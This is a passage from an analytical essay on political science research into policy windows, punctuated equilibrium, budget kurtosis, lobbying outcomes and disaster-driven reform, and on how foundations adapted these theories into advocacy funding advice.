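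They named the wave of enthusiasm after the economist Anthony Downs, though they drew a different conclusion from his work. In 1972 Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", which begins with a problem that experts know about and the public ignores. An event then alarms people, who are confident for a while that the country can solve the problem. They later learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest fades as people grow discouraged or bored and another problem takes over. After that, the old one gets only occasional attention.

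Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls while the problem remains, but he also remarked briefly that programmes and agencies created at the height of interest tend to survive its decline. Baumgartner and Jones made this lasting effect the centre of their account, arguing that attention also leaves different people in charge after it fades.

### Why a first opening might be decisive

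Suppose a government sets up a regulator during eighteen months of public alarm. The founding law defines the problem, assigns a committee to oversee the regulator and determines what kind of experts it will hire. Companies then recruit people who know its rules. When the public moves on, the regulator, the committee and the companies' specialists make nearly all the decisions, perhaps for twenty years, and negative feedback protects their way of doing things. Someone with a better idea in the sixth month of the alarm had to persuade a few people who were still drafting, but by the fifth year would have to win over this established group or attract enough attention to bypass it.

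Baumgartner and Jones say in the proposal that positive feedback works for brief periods but can affect policy for decades. This is the strongest reason in either theory for treating the first opening on a subject as decisive. Kingdon had noticed that a new principle benefits from inertia once it is law. Baumgartner and Jones add the mechanism, and their argument holds even if later windows are not rare, because advocates will then face defenders who did not exist the first time.

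Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) argue in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that officials often keep a policy running long after the problem it addressed has eased, because they have made long-term budget commitments and come to identify with the programme.

The nuclear case also shows a limit of the argument. The AEC lasted 28 years, until criticism led to a second opening and a replacement institution that still regulates American reactors. The advantage therefore belonged to whoever shaped the most recent institutions, which need not be the first. The first institutions favoured the technology's promoters over people worried about its dangers, so an early opening may be bad for critics if early interest in a technology is enthusiastic.

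The eight subjects show that policy monopolies can last for decades and can collapse, but not how often either happens. Baumgartner and Jones picked the subjects, and several interested them because a powerful industry had lost its hold. Whether lasting institutions would justify one large bet also depends on other factors, including how soon transformative AI arrives.

### Limited attention and friction

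In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner extended the theory from particular subsystems to government in general. They could now explain a jump with two more ordinary facts, without a monopoly or even a dramatic event.

One reason policy changes in jumps is that attention is scarce. Officials have to notice a problem, decide what kind of problem it is and think of a response, and they neglect other problems while they do. The other reason is friction, the effort and rules that delay a government's response to new information until pressure has built up. An American bill needs the approval of a committee and both houses, often with 60 votes in the Senate, and then the president's signature.

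*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) explains the effect by analogy with pushing a weight along a sticky surface. The weight does not move until the push is stronger than the friction, and then it lurches. Suppose a problem gets worse by one unit every year. A government without friction would respond with one unit of policy each year. A government that acts only when the backlog reaches six units would do nothing for five years and then make a change of six units in the sixth, even though the problem grew no faster that year than before.

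Governments underreact for a long time and then sometimes overreact. As the Washington lobbyist Tom Korologos put it, "the things Congress does best are nothing and overreacting."

Smoking shows how long the build-up can take. Research had linked cigarettes to cancer for decades before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, and according to Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, it took another ten years to convince Congress that policy had to change. In the 1990s the tobacco companies agreed to pay the states hundreds of billions of dollars. The push for this settlement came from a new venue. Baumgartner and Jones trace most of it to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and other states copied.

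An observer could predict the jump in the invented example by measuring the backlog, but real thresholds change. As Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues explain, a government may take up a moderate problem in a quiet year and ignore a much worse one during a war or a recession. The threshold falls when leaders already care about a related subject, and it rises when the people affected vote for the other party. They conclude that there is no simple relationship between how bad a problem is and when a government will respond.

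### Measuring the jumps

If this is right, annual policy changes should include many tiny ones, but fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than expected by chance. Budgets are convenient for checking this because they come out every year in numbers.

The usual measure is kurtosis, E[(x−μ)⁴]/σ⁴, where x is the change in a given year, μ is the average change, σ is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), and E means "take the average of". The fourth power makes extreme years dominate the result. A year 1 percentage point from the average contributes 1 to the sum, while a year 9 points away contributes 6,561. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its width.

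Take two invented budgets over ten years:

- Budget A grows by 6% every second year and not at all in the years between. Its average change is 3%, every year is 3 points from that average, and σ is 3. The kurtosis is 81/81, or 1.
- Budget B grows by 2% in nine of the years and by 12% in the other one. Its average change is also 3%. Nine years are 1 point from the average and one is 9 points away, so σ² is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9 and σ is again 3. The average fourth power is (9 × 1 + 6,561)/10 = 657, and the kurtosis is 657/81, or about 8.1.

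Both budgets end the decade about 34% larger. They have the same average and the same standard deviation, and only the kurtosis shows that B did much of its growing in a single year. (No ten numbers can have a kurtosis above 8.1, so the much higher values for real budgets need longer series.)

Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues calculated the figure for 13 series from the United States. These are some of the results, with the bell curve for comparison. L-kurtosis is a version of the measure that is much less sensitive to a single extreme value.

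| Changes in | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3 | about 0.12 |
| Presidential election results, by county | 8.24 | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories, by subject | 26.87 | 0.28 |
| Bills introduced in the Senate | 66.00 | 0.23 |
| House hearings | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Laws passed | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Total federal spending | 56.04 | 0.54 |
| Budget authority in 62 categories | 66.47 | 0.48 |

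Every series is far from the bell curve. The researchers had also predicted that kurtosis would rise at each step from public input to final decision, because each step adds friction, and they report this pattern for Belgium and Denmark as well as the United States. The American figures support the prediction for budgets, which have a much higher L-kurtosis than any other series. They support it less well for legislation, since laws score lower than House hearings on both measures even though passing a law takes far more agreement than holding a hearing. The 66 for Senate bills seems to come from a few extreme values, since their L-kurtosis is among the lowest in the table.

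Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that budgets in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary, follow the same pattern as American ones. In most of them, increases were more punctuated than cuts, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. They also argued that budget changes follow a power function, in which frequency falls by a fixed ratio each time the size of the change doubles. With an exponent of 2, a change ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, whereas under a bell curve it would practically never happen.

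That stronger claim has since been questioned, partly by the same researchers. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, where a power function appears as a straight line, is a misleading guide to whether budgets follow one. The extreme changes are still there even if they follow a different curve.

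Pooling many categories also makes punctuation look stronger than it is. If changes have a standard deviation of 1 in half of a budget's categories and 5 in the other half, and each category follows its own bell curve, then no category is punctuated, but the kurtosis of all the changes together is about 5.6. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a value of 66, because almost all the volatility would have to come from two or so of the 62 categories. Still, a high kurtosis for a whole government doesn't show that every subject in it is punctuated.

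### What the distribution cannot date

The kurtosis of Budget B is 8.1 whether the 12% year comes first, fifth or last, because the calculation ignores the order of the years. High kurtosis therefore shows that most of the change will come in a few years, but not whether next year will be one of them. In pooled data, it also doesn't show which subject will jump.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues accept this in their 2006 review. They think the theory allows accurate predictions only about the system as a whole. For a particular policy, researchers can predict well in periods that happen to contain no jump, or explain a jump once they know which campaign succeeded.

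The largest breaks have recognisable causes in hindsight. In *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014) found that American federal spending from 1791 to 2010 had stable periods separated by breaks that coincided with wars or economic collapse. But shocks of that size don't fully explain the pattern. In French budgets going back to the nineteenth century, Baumgartner and two other colleagues found a nearly as strong pattern after they removed the years of war and occupation.

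These studies support two of the funders' premises, that large changes come in clusters and that, except for Kingdon's cases of budgets and expiring laws, nobody can foresee their dates. They don't support the claim that a particular year is *the* window. A funder who believes that needs evidence about the issue itself, such as a bill with enough votes to pass.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

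Budgets leave out most of what lobbyists and advocates do, so Baumgartner, Berry and three other political scientists sampled the issues that people in Washington were lobbying on and followed what happened to each one. They published the results in 2009 as *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which several of Karnofsky's colleagues later read.

Earlier research tended to focus on famous fights or on bills that reached a vote, which makes success look common. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving those that filed more reports a better chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials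 between 1999 and 2002 and tracked every issue for about four years.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had not changed on 69% of the issues after two years, or on 59% after four. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot: 27 of the 40 changes after four years were significant. The number of modest changes did not grow in the second half of the study, while ten more issues went from no change to a significant one. If policy moved mainly in small steps, modest changes should have outnumbered significant ones.

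"Significant" here means having a large effect on the people the policy covers. The Medicare prescription drug benefit qualifies, but so does a change that matters greatly to just one industry, so many of the 27 were much smaller than the break-up of the nuclear monopoly. Changes as large as that break-up need a new image of the issue, and the researchers found very few issues on which anyone changed how the whole policy community saw the subject within four years, though advocates tried constantly.

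The study's findings complicate the idea that large changes need public attention. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues with high or very high visibility and on 21 of the other 64, so just over half of the changes were on less visible issues. The rate of change was higher on the more visible issues, but the researchers' test across all levels of visibility did not find a statistically significant difference.

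Advocates usually persisted. On 62 of the 98 issues, they had started work before the issue entered the study and were still working on it after the first two years. Scheduled renewals of laws were a fairly small part of lobbyists' work, although Kingdon had found them to be a large part of Congress's work.

#### What money bought

The researchers grouped the participants on each issue into "sides" that wanted the same outcome, then compared the sides' lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, members, and former officials on the payroll. The result that surprised people most was that the side with more resources won only 45% to 56% of the time, depending on the resource. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

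Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak link between money and policy outcomes, and they don't conclude that money is useless. Rich organisations usually face other rich organisations, because a serious threat to an existing policy brings out its defenders. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. Wealthy interests may also have got much of what they wanted in earlier rounds, so that existing policy already reflects their strength and the fight is over adjustments.

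Large imbalances in resources were rare, but they had some effect. Supporters of change had a large advantage on 12 issues and got some change on five of them. Defenders of existing policy had one on seven issues and kept the policy in place on six. The researchers also estimated that, other things equal, moving from the bottom fifth of relative resources to the top fifth would raise the chance that a side seeking change got some within two years from 17% to 32%. A funder might reasonably think that increase worth paying for, but after four years the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

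The White House's position mattered much more. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration actively sought change, but on only one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. This fits Kingdon's view that a new president can open or close a policy window within weeks, which a foundation cannot do with money.

For a philanthropist, these findings are a clearer reason to avoid campaign spending than to fund capacity building. The study measured the resources that pay for lobbying. It did not compare advocates who had a detailed bill ready with those who did not, and foundations and think tanks made up only 6% of the major interest groups it identified. Many policy fights last six years or more, which is a reason to keep an organisation going through quiet periods, but this doesn't show how much the organisation adds.

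Four years is also a short time to judge whether a victory will last. The study counted the Bush administration's approval of a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as a significant change. But the Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010, and the waste stayed at the power stations. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have gone back to all 98 issues to see whether the victories have lasted.

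## 1998 to 2025: what research found about the number, length and predictability of windows

A funder waiting for a policy window needs to know how often windows open, how long they stay open and whether they can be predicted. Researchers have used Kingdon's term hundreds of times, but few have tried to measure any of these things. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues, but they did not have to identify when a window was open.

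### How often windows open

In *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998), the Canadian political scientist Michael Howlett made the most direct attempt to test Kingdon's theory. He noted that researchers had applied it to subjects from European privatisation to American drug policy without testing it. He sorted windows into four types, by whether they open in the politics stream or the problem stream and by how far formal procedure governs them. He expected the most procedural types to open most often.

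To check this, Howlett counted how often six issues came up in Canada's House of Commons in 183 periods of about a month between 1977 and 1992. The issues formed three related pairs: acid rain and nuclear power, Indigenous affairs and the constitution, and drugs and capital punishment. He compared the counts with press coverage, crime and unemployment figures, and the dates of elections, budgets, throne speeches (in which a government announces its programme) and conferences of the prime minister and provincial premiers.

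| Type of window | What opens it | Evidence Howlett looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A procedural event, such as an election or a budget | More mentions around these events | Some link on all six issues |
| Spillover | Attention to a related subject | Mentions of paired issues rising together | Strong for Indigenous affairs and the constitution, weak for acid rain and nuclear power, absent for drugs and capital punishment |
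| Discretionary | A politician's decision to take up a public concern | Press coverage, crime or unemployment rising before mentions do | Clearest for press coverage of capital punishment; weaker for crime and drugs |
| Random | A crisis or accident | Mentions with no regular cycle | None on any issue |

Howlett concluded that routine windows are much more common than the least procedural types, that spillover windows may also be quite common, and that random windows are rare. He also warned that six issues is a small sample.

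"Common" here means that a pattern turned up on many of the issues. Howlett did not count individual openings, and the links with budgets, speeches and conferences are weak. The strongest is a correlation of 0.272 between the premiers' conferences and mentions of the constitution, so the conferences account for only about 7% of the variation in how often members mentioned the constitution. The spillover between the constitution and Indigenous affairs is much stronger, at 0.523, or 27% of the variation. But Canada was renegotiating its constitution in those years and Indigenous rights were part of the negotiations, so members may have been discussing one subject under two headings.

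The finding about random windows is the least convincing. Howlett reasoned that random openings would leave no regular cycles in the counts, and he found cycles on every issue, such as a yearly and a half-yearly one for acid rain. But a parliament that breaks every summer will produce cycles in almost any subject. The counts also look less random if members discuss an accident for several months, even if nobody could have predicted it. The period included the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so a test that detects no random window for nuclear power may be bad at detecting them. In *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, Soroka (1999) objected to Howlett's data, statistics and reading of the theories. Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue.

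#### Disasters

Disasters are probably the policy windows that people think of first. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some of them change the agenda and, eventually, policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a clear example of one that did. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months later.

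In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland studied aviation security, the attacks of 11 September 2001, earthquakes and hurricanes. He looked for the conditions under which a disaster leads to change, including press attention, importance to a large part of the public, and existing advocacy groups and policy ideas on the issue. A foundation can pay for groups and ideas in advance, which gives some support to the funders' third premise, that what is ready shapes what governments adopt. Birkland also distinguishes changing a policy from learning, since a legislature can pass a law after a disaster and learn nothing about how to prevent the next one. Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, treats this distinction as central to the book.

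Birkland's conditions help in judging a particular disaster but don't give the share of disasters that open a window. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing that, using data from 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). The researchers measured how much each country's average score rose between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, and checked whether scores rose more in countries where floods, storms and other hazards had been more frequent or severe than usual for that country in the first period.

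Most countries reported some improvement, but those hit hardest by disasters did not improve more than the others. The relationship between severity and improvement was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers measured severity by deaths, people affected or money lost, and it stayed that way when they allowed for national income, starting scores and type of hazard. Chile and Japan were both rich countries that had suffered heavy losses by their own standards, but Chile's average score rose by 0.85 points, among the largest increases in the study, while Japan's barely moved.

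This is strong evidence against the idea that a worse disaster reliably produces more reform, but weaker evidence about policy windows. Governments rated themselves, and a disaster that exposes poor preparation could lead an honest government to lower its own score. Adding up four years of hazards also obscures any single shocking event, which is what Kingdon and Birkland had in mind. And windows could have opened in many of these countries and closed without any reform, which Kingdon's theory allows.

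#### Sixty years of American policy histories

In *Artists of the Possible* (2014), Matt Grossmann, another American political scientist, started from policy changes and worked back to their causes. He collected 268 books and articles by historians of American domestic policy, covering 14 policy areas from 1945 to 2004, and recorded each change the historians considered significant and who or what they credited for it. The list had 790 changes, including laws, executive orders, agency rules and court decisions.

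That is an average of about 0.94 significant changes per area per year (790 divided by 14 areas and 60 years), but the changes were spread very unevenly. Grossmann found an unusually productive period from 1961 to 1976, which he calls the "Long Great Society", when the federal government made major changes in many areas at once. Howlett had quoted a similar idea from the political scientist Andrew McFarland, who thought reform tends to rise and fall in hundreds of areas together.

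Grossmann's results fit the first premise, that large changes come in bunches, but not the usual explanation for this. Public attention to a subject did not predict well how much policy changed. Historians mostly credited presidents, long-serving legislators and interest groups who had learned to work together, and gave much less credit to public opinion or dramatic events. If they are right, a funder gains more from lasting relationships with those people than from preparing for a surge of public attention.

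Grossmann's findings depend on the judgement of historians, who work largely from official papers and interviews with insiders and so may overrate what insiders did. Historians also write about changes that happened, so the list of 790 changes doesn't show how many promising moments came to nothing. Grossmann's average is therefore a rate of policy change, not of window openings.

### How long windows last

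No study in this literature gives a typical length for a window, but Howlett's figures allow a rough calculation of a related measure, how quickly a burst of parliamentary attention fades. For capital punishment and the constitution, he fitted a model in which a fixed share of any unusual rise in mentions carries over to the next month. The shares for the two issues are 0.48 and 0.49, so in the model about a quarter of the rise is left after two months and about 12% after three (0.49³ ≈ 0.12).

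A funder shouldn't conclude from these figures that windows last three months, because most of the rises behind them were too small for any lobbyist to call a window, and officials can keep working on a bill long after members of Congress stop making speeches about its subject. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, but took seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act.

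That difference comes partly from the events themselves and may come partly from institutions. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, used existing case studies from Europe, Asia, Latin America and the United States to work out how political rules affect each part of Kingdon's theory. Their discussion of timing starts with "veto points", the stages at which somebody can block a measure. A prime minister whose party holds a majority in parliament faces few of them, so a short window may be enough. An American president faces many more and usually needs a longer window.

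The number of veto points therefore affects how long a window needs to stay open, which can differ from how long it does. The difference matters most after a subject has reached the agenda. Some researchers now distinguish an agenda window, when advocates can get officials to take up a subject, from a decision window, when they can get a measure passed. Officials took up Ellwood's HMO proposal quickly, but it was slow to pass.

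Bolukbasi and Yıldırım also argue that windows last longer where responsibilities are unclear. Their main example is a study of the European Union's sugar policy reform. Sugar was an agricultural subject, but changing the rules also affected trade and aid to poor countries, and the boundaries between these policies were unclear. The opening in agriculture led to openings in trade and development, and advocates had more time to use them. In monetary union, where the rules were clearer, reforms in neighbouring fields gave advocates fewer such chances.

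By the same reasoning, a new technology that several departments can claim should have longer windows than a field with one settled regulator. This is plausible, but it rests on a few case studies, and Bolukbasi and Yıldırım offer it as a guide for future research. Even the order of magnitude of a window's length depends on whether "window" means a chance to pass one bill or a period that favours reform in general, such as Grossmann's Long Great Society, which lasted about fifteen years.

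### Whether anyone can foresee them

Howlett thought his results were useful in practice because advocates can plan around routine windows. Combined mentions of the six issues rose in the months before an election and again just after it. This agrees with Kingdon's view that elections open windows, though the run-up may matter as well as the aftermath.

But the timing of a "routine" window can still be hard to predict. Canada had no fixed election dates in those years. Voters elected a minority government in May 1979, the opposition defeated its budget that December, and the country voted again in February 1980. An advocate in the summer of 1979 could be sure of another election within five years, but had no good reason to plan for one in February.

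Discretionary windows sometimes come with a short warning. Press coverage of capital punishment tended to rise about two months before members of parliament took up the subject. That is enough time to brief a legislator or update a draft bill, but not to found an institute. On most of the other issues, press coverage gave little or no warning, and on some, parliament seemed to lead the press.

A funder may also be able to predict which stream a window will open in, even if it can't predict when. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım cite a comparison of telecommunications policy in China and India. In China, which tended to make large changes all at once, windows opened in the politics stream, and advocates did best to have a proposal ready for a change in the top leadership. India usually changed policy step by step. Windows there opened in the problem stream, so advocates did better to fit their proposals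 to whatever problem worried officials.

Forecasting a disaster's effect on policy requires predicting both the disaster and whether the government will respond with reform. Engineers can estimate how often a region will have a severe flood. But the results of Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that knowing exactly how severe the floods would be is not enough to predict which governments would improve their policies afterwards.

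### The problem of hindsight

In many studies of policy windows, the researcher starts with a law that passed, finds an election or crisis shortly before it, and calls that the window. Some election or crisis nearly always comes shortly before a law, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. If "window" means the period in which a measure succeeded, the claim that measures succeed in windows is true by definition.

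A second objection is that researchers prefer successes, and this distorts the odds. Suppose someone lists 100 openings in advance, using a fixed rule such as "the first year of a new government", and 15 of them lead to a major law. Another five major laws pass at other times. A researcher who studies only the 20 laws will find a window before 15 of them and report, correctly, that 75% of major laws came through a window. A funder who reads this may think that a window offers a very good chance of success, when the chance in any one window was 15%. (Kingdon's own case studies included proposals that went nowhere, so this is more a criticism of those who followed him.)

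Two reviews in 2016 found other weaknesses in much of this research. *A River Runs Through It*, by Michael Jones, Holly Peterson and colleagues, examined more than 300 articles from 2000 to 2013 that applied Kingdon's framework and found inconsistent definitions. Two studies that both report a "window" may therefore not have observed the same kind of thing. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, by Paul Cairney and Michael Jones, found that many applications engaged only superficially with the theory. Most described a single case in Kingdon's terms, and few began with a hypothesis that the case could have contradicted.

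The later count by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that most articles citing Kingdon's framework do not use it. Of 3,459 articles that cited his book or the standard summaries of the framework, 334 (fewer than one in ten) said in the abstract that they applied or tested it, and 73 of those combined it with other theories.

DeLeo and colleagues try to fix these problems by bringing together shared hypotheses and advice on measuring each concept, so that different studies can test the same claim. One hypothesis is that a proposal which fails Kingdon's survival tests, such as technical feasibility and acceptable values, is much less likely to reach the agenda. A researcher could try to refute this by rating proposals before anyone knows their fate, then waiting to see which ones officials take up. Another hypothesis is that a window opens in the problem stream when an indicator worsens, a focusing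 event occurs or an existing programme gets bad feedback. This is harder to refute, because at least one of these things is happening in most fields most of the time.

Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) point out in *Who Is a Stream?* that Kingdon describes streams that flow and meet but is vague about who acts in each. This gap also affects the hypotheses. They propose assigning a different group to each stream, with experts defining the problem, people attached to a particular policy tool such as emissions trading, and political coalitions fighting over what to adopt. A researcher can identify these groups before a decision, whereas a "policy entrepreneur" is much easier to recognise after succeeding.

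The work on institutions helps in a similar way, since a researcher can count veto points before a bill passes or fails. Howlett, like Nohrstedt and colleagues, also avoided the worst of the hindsight problem by using a rule to choose events instead of starting from successful laws. Neither found the strong, regular link between an opening and its result that the success stories suggest. The shared hypotheses cover what makes a change more or less likely, but not the size of the effect or how often opportunities will arise.

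### When nobody has a proposal ready

Kingdon assumed that officials have too many ideas to choose from. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) think this is often true but not always. They distinguish "interpretative ambiguity", where officials have plenty of information and disagree about what it means, from "epistemic ambiguity", where officials know too little to tell what kind of problem they face or which facts to collect.

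Their example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows the cause, whether the change will last or which districts are in danger, so nobody can say whether a sea wall would work. Once measurements are available, people can argue about sea walls and building bans in the way Kingdon describes, with rival groups promoting different solutions.

In the early stage, specialists can't judge a proposal by Kingdon's criteria. Technical feasibility is the hardest to assess because it depends on facts nobody has yet. Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that governments sometimes act anyway, with what they call "ad-hoc solutions", whereas Kingdon's theory would predict little action without a workable proposal. Officials may restrict something until there is evidence that it is safe, guard against the worst outcome they can imagine, copy a measure from another field, or pass something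 largely symbolic. They cite the European Community's moratorium on genetically modified organisms, which governments adopted while the evidence of harm was still unclear.

Uncertainty can also lead politicians to do nothing, since they risk blame if they act on a problem they don't understand. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect action mainly when the public is already alarmed and someone with authority says that waiting is more dangerous than acting. They call such a person a "problem broker", someone who defines the problem without necessarily promoting a solution. When there is little data, they expect the broker's reputation to matter more than usual.

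Their argument is theoretical, and they say that it still needs testing, though they support it with examples. The examples also leave room for doubt about how unprepared the officials were. European governments had written the precautionary principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, several years before the moratorium. The officials who restricted modified crops were therefore using an idea that others had already prepared for environmental policy in general.

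The third premise should therefore treat proposals and people separately. Birkland's conditions suggest that existing policy ideas matter after disasters, and they probably matter most when the kind of disaster is familiar. Engineers knew a great deal about oil tankers before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. If the problem is new, a detailed bill may address the wrong version of it. For example, a bill that requires safety tests for one kind of AI model may be of little use after an accident with a different kind. Trusted experts, general principles and measures that officials can adapt should keep more of their value, because they don't depend on predicting the problem correctly.

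Hemesath and Wenzelburger also expect the early stage to end. As evidence builds up, specialists can test proposals properly, interest groups settle on their positions, and smaller adjustments replace sweeping ideas. Detailed proposals then become more useful. On this account, a fully drafted bill that a funder has paid for may be too specific for the first window but well suited to a later one. By then, however, early measures may have gained defenders, which could make it harder to change course.

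### A rate for a new technology

None of this research shows reliably how often windows open for a new technology. Health, governance and the environment account for 65% of the applications that DeLeo and colleagues counted, while technology is one of sixteen fields that together account for 19%. Even a good average from other fields would be hard to apply to a new technology, because it would mix long-established subjects, where policy monopolies limit change, with new ones, where no monopoly has formed.

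Counting windows for the technology itself doesn't help much either, because there are so few. Suppose a government has had three undisputed windows for legislation on a new technology in four years. If windows open independently and at a steady rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.15 to 2.2 a year. At the low end, windows come six or seven years apart on average, and there is a 63% chance that none will open in the next three years. At the high end, they come about every five and a half months on average, and the chance of three years without one is roughly 0.1%.

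The same record fits both rates, although the next window would be much more valuable if the lower rate is correct. The true uncertainty is wider, because the steady rate is assumed for convenience. Spillover makes one window more likely to lead to another, while a first law can satisfy politicians and end their interest for years.

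## 2008 to 2015: foundations turn the theories into funding advice

Foundations were already paying for advocacy and could not wait for political scientists to measure policy windows. If a law takes ten years to pass, the funder has little to judge its grants by in the meantime. The consultants who evaluated those grants turned to political science for help. Julia Coffman's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* (Global Family Research Project, 2007) introduced evaluators to Kingdon's theory and described punctuated equilibrium as one of the "more technical" alternatives.

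### "Large Leaps" and "Policy Windows"

Sarah Stachowiak, an evaluator at the Seattle firm Organizational Research Services, gave both theories friendlier labels in *Pathways for Change*, which summarised six theories of policy change for people who fund, run or evaluate advocacy. It came out in 2008 or 2009 (the later edition gives both dates) with support from a foundation, The California Endowment. An expanded edition in 2013 covered ten theories. Its publisher, the Center for Evaluation Innovation, counts it among its most popular publications. The nonprofit Candid also includes the original six in its advice for funders, *Six Pathways of Policy Change*.

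Stachowiak calls punctuated equilibrium "Large Leaps". According to Stachowiak, large-scale change becomes possible when people define an issue differently, new participants get involved, or the media and the public pay more attention, though none of these guarantees it. Stachowiak advises advocates to reframe the issue, mobilise supporters, seek press coverage and question policies "at fundamental levels", and not to focus on administrative rules.

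Stachowiak presents Kingdon's theory as "Policy Windows", in which advocates work on all three streams. They can track indicators and reframe the problem, develop solutions through research, and build coalitions or hold demonstrations to shift the political climate. They also need the knowledge, time, relationships and reputation to recognise a window and use it. Stachowiak calls an organisation's capacity for advocacy critical to applying any of the theories. Funders therefore had a short, practical argument for capacity building, linked to Kingdon's theory, years before AI risk funders became interested in policy.

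Stachowiak conveys much of the original theories faithfully, including the policy monopoly, the scarcity of attention and Kingdon's observation that advocates can attach a solution to a problem that became prominent without their help. The omissions mostly concern timing.

| Subject | Original theories and later research | Stachowiak's briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | A precondition for large change in the 1993 theory, but just over half the changes in the later lobbying study were on less visible issues | Large-scale change is unlikely without more of it |
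| Venues | Losers take the fight to a court, a state or another committee | Mentioned as an assumption, missing from the Large Leaps tactics |
| After the change | New institutions defend the new policy, often for decades | Large change creates or abolishes institutions, with nothing on how they then behave |
| Streams needed | A problem or a political change can put a subject on the agenda, and a decision is likeliest with all three streams | At least two for serious attention, and success is likeliest with all three |
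| Preparing a proposal | Often years of "softening up" | Research and publications, with no indication of how long they take |
| Closing of windows | Fading attention, departing officials, a weak law that satisfies everyone | Not covered |

Funders who follow the advice to leave administrative rules alone could miss chances to change policy. The Calvert Cliffs ruling, which helped break the nuclear monopoly, was about the procedure for licensing reactors.

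The second edition also makes a stronger claim about change. When all the conditions coincide, change "generally is not incremental" in the first edition and is "exponential" in the second. Baumgartner and Jones argued that one change can make another more likely for a while, but not that policy grows exponentially. The 2013 bibliography lists their 1993 book but neither *The Politics of Attention* nor *Lobbying and Policy Change*. A funder who relied on the 2013 edition would not have learned about friction, or how often lobbying leaves policy unchanged.

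The biggest change was that the theories became strategies for advocates to choose from. Stachowiak recommends "Large Leaps" to groups that want large-scale change and are good at dealing with the media, and "Policy Windows" to groups that can work on several streams at once. But Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones were describing how governments behave, and a charity's skill with the media does not make Congress more prone to sudden change. Stachowiak also suggests that advocates may do better with one broad theory than with several, which may stop them from trying a little of everything, a habit Stachowiak calls the "kitchen sink" syndrome. For a funder, though, the two theories are more useful together, because punctuated equilibrium explains why policy on a subject can go unchanged for decades, and policy windows theory explains what to have ready when change becomes possible.

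### Evaluating advocates instead of advocacy

Stachowiak drew a map for each theory, leading from tactics through intermediate results, such as greater awareness or "political will", to a change in policy. A funder could check the intermediate results along the way. In their 2011 essay *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that such plans were loose guides at best. Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had written a history of the conservative legal movement, and Schmitt had been director of policy and research at George Soros's Open Society Institute.

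Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a "cap and trade" law to limit carbon emissions. Both lasted a decade or more, were well funded and won support from business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", and that most campaigns end like the climate one.

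If they are right, a funder learns little from whether a particular campaign won, and interim victories can also mislead. Winning a state ballot may be a fluke. A modest law can persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust its supporters and provoke its opponents. An issue can also stay off the agenda for decades and then return "quite abruptly and without warning".

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to spread their grants across many organisations, strategies and even issues, and to judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period. Funders should also ask whether advocates have a plausible plan for protecting what they win, because some reforms don't last. Airline deregulation survived, but the 1986 tax reform, one of the successes Kingdon added to his second edition, was gradually undone. Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates rather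 than acts of advocacy, looking for "strategic capacity", an organisation's ability to notice political shifts, understand its opponents and adapt.

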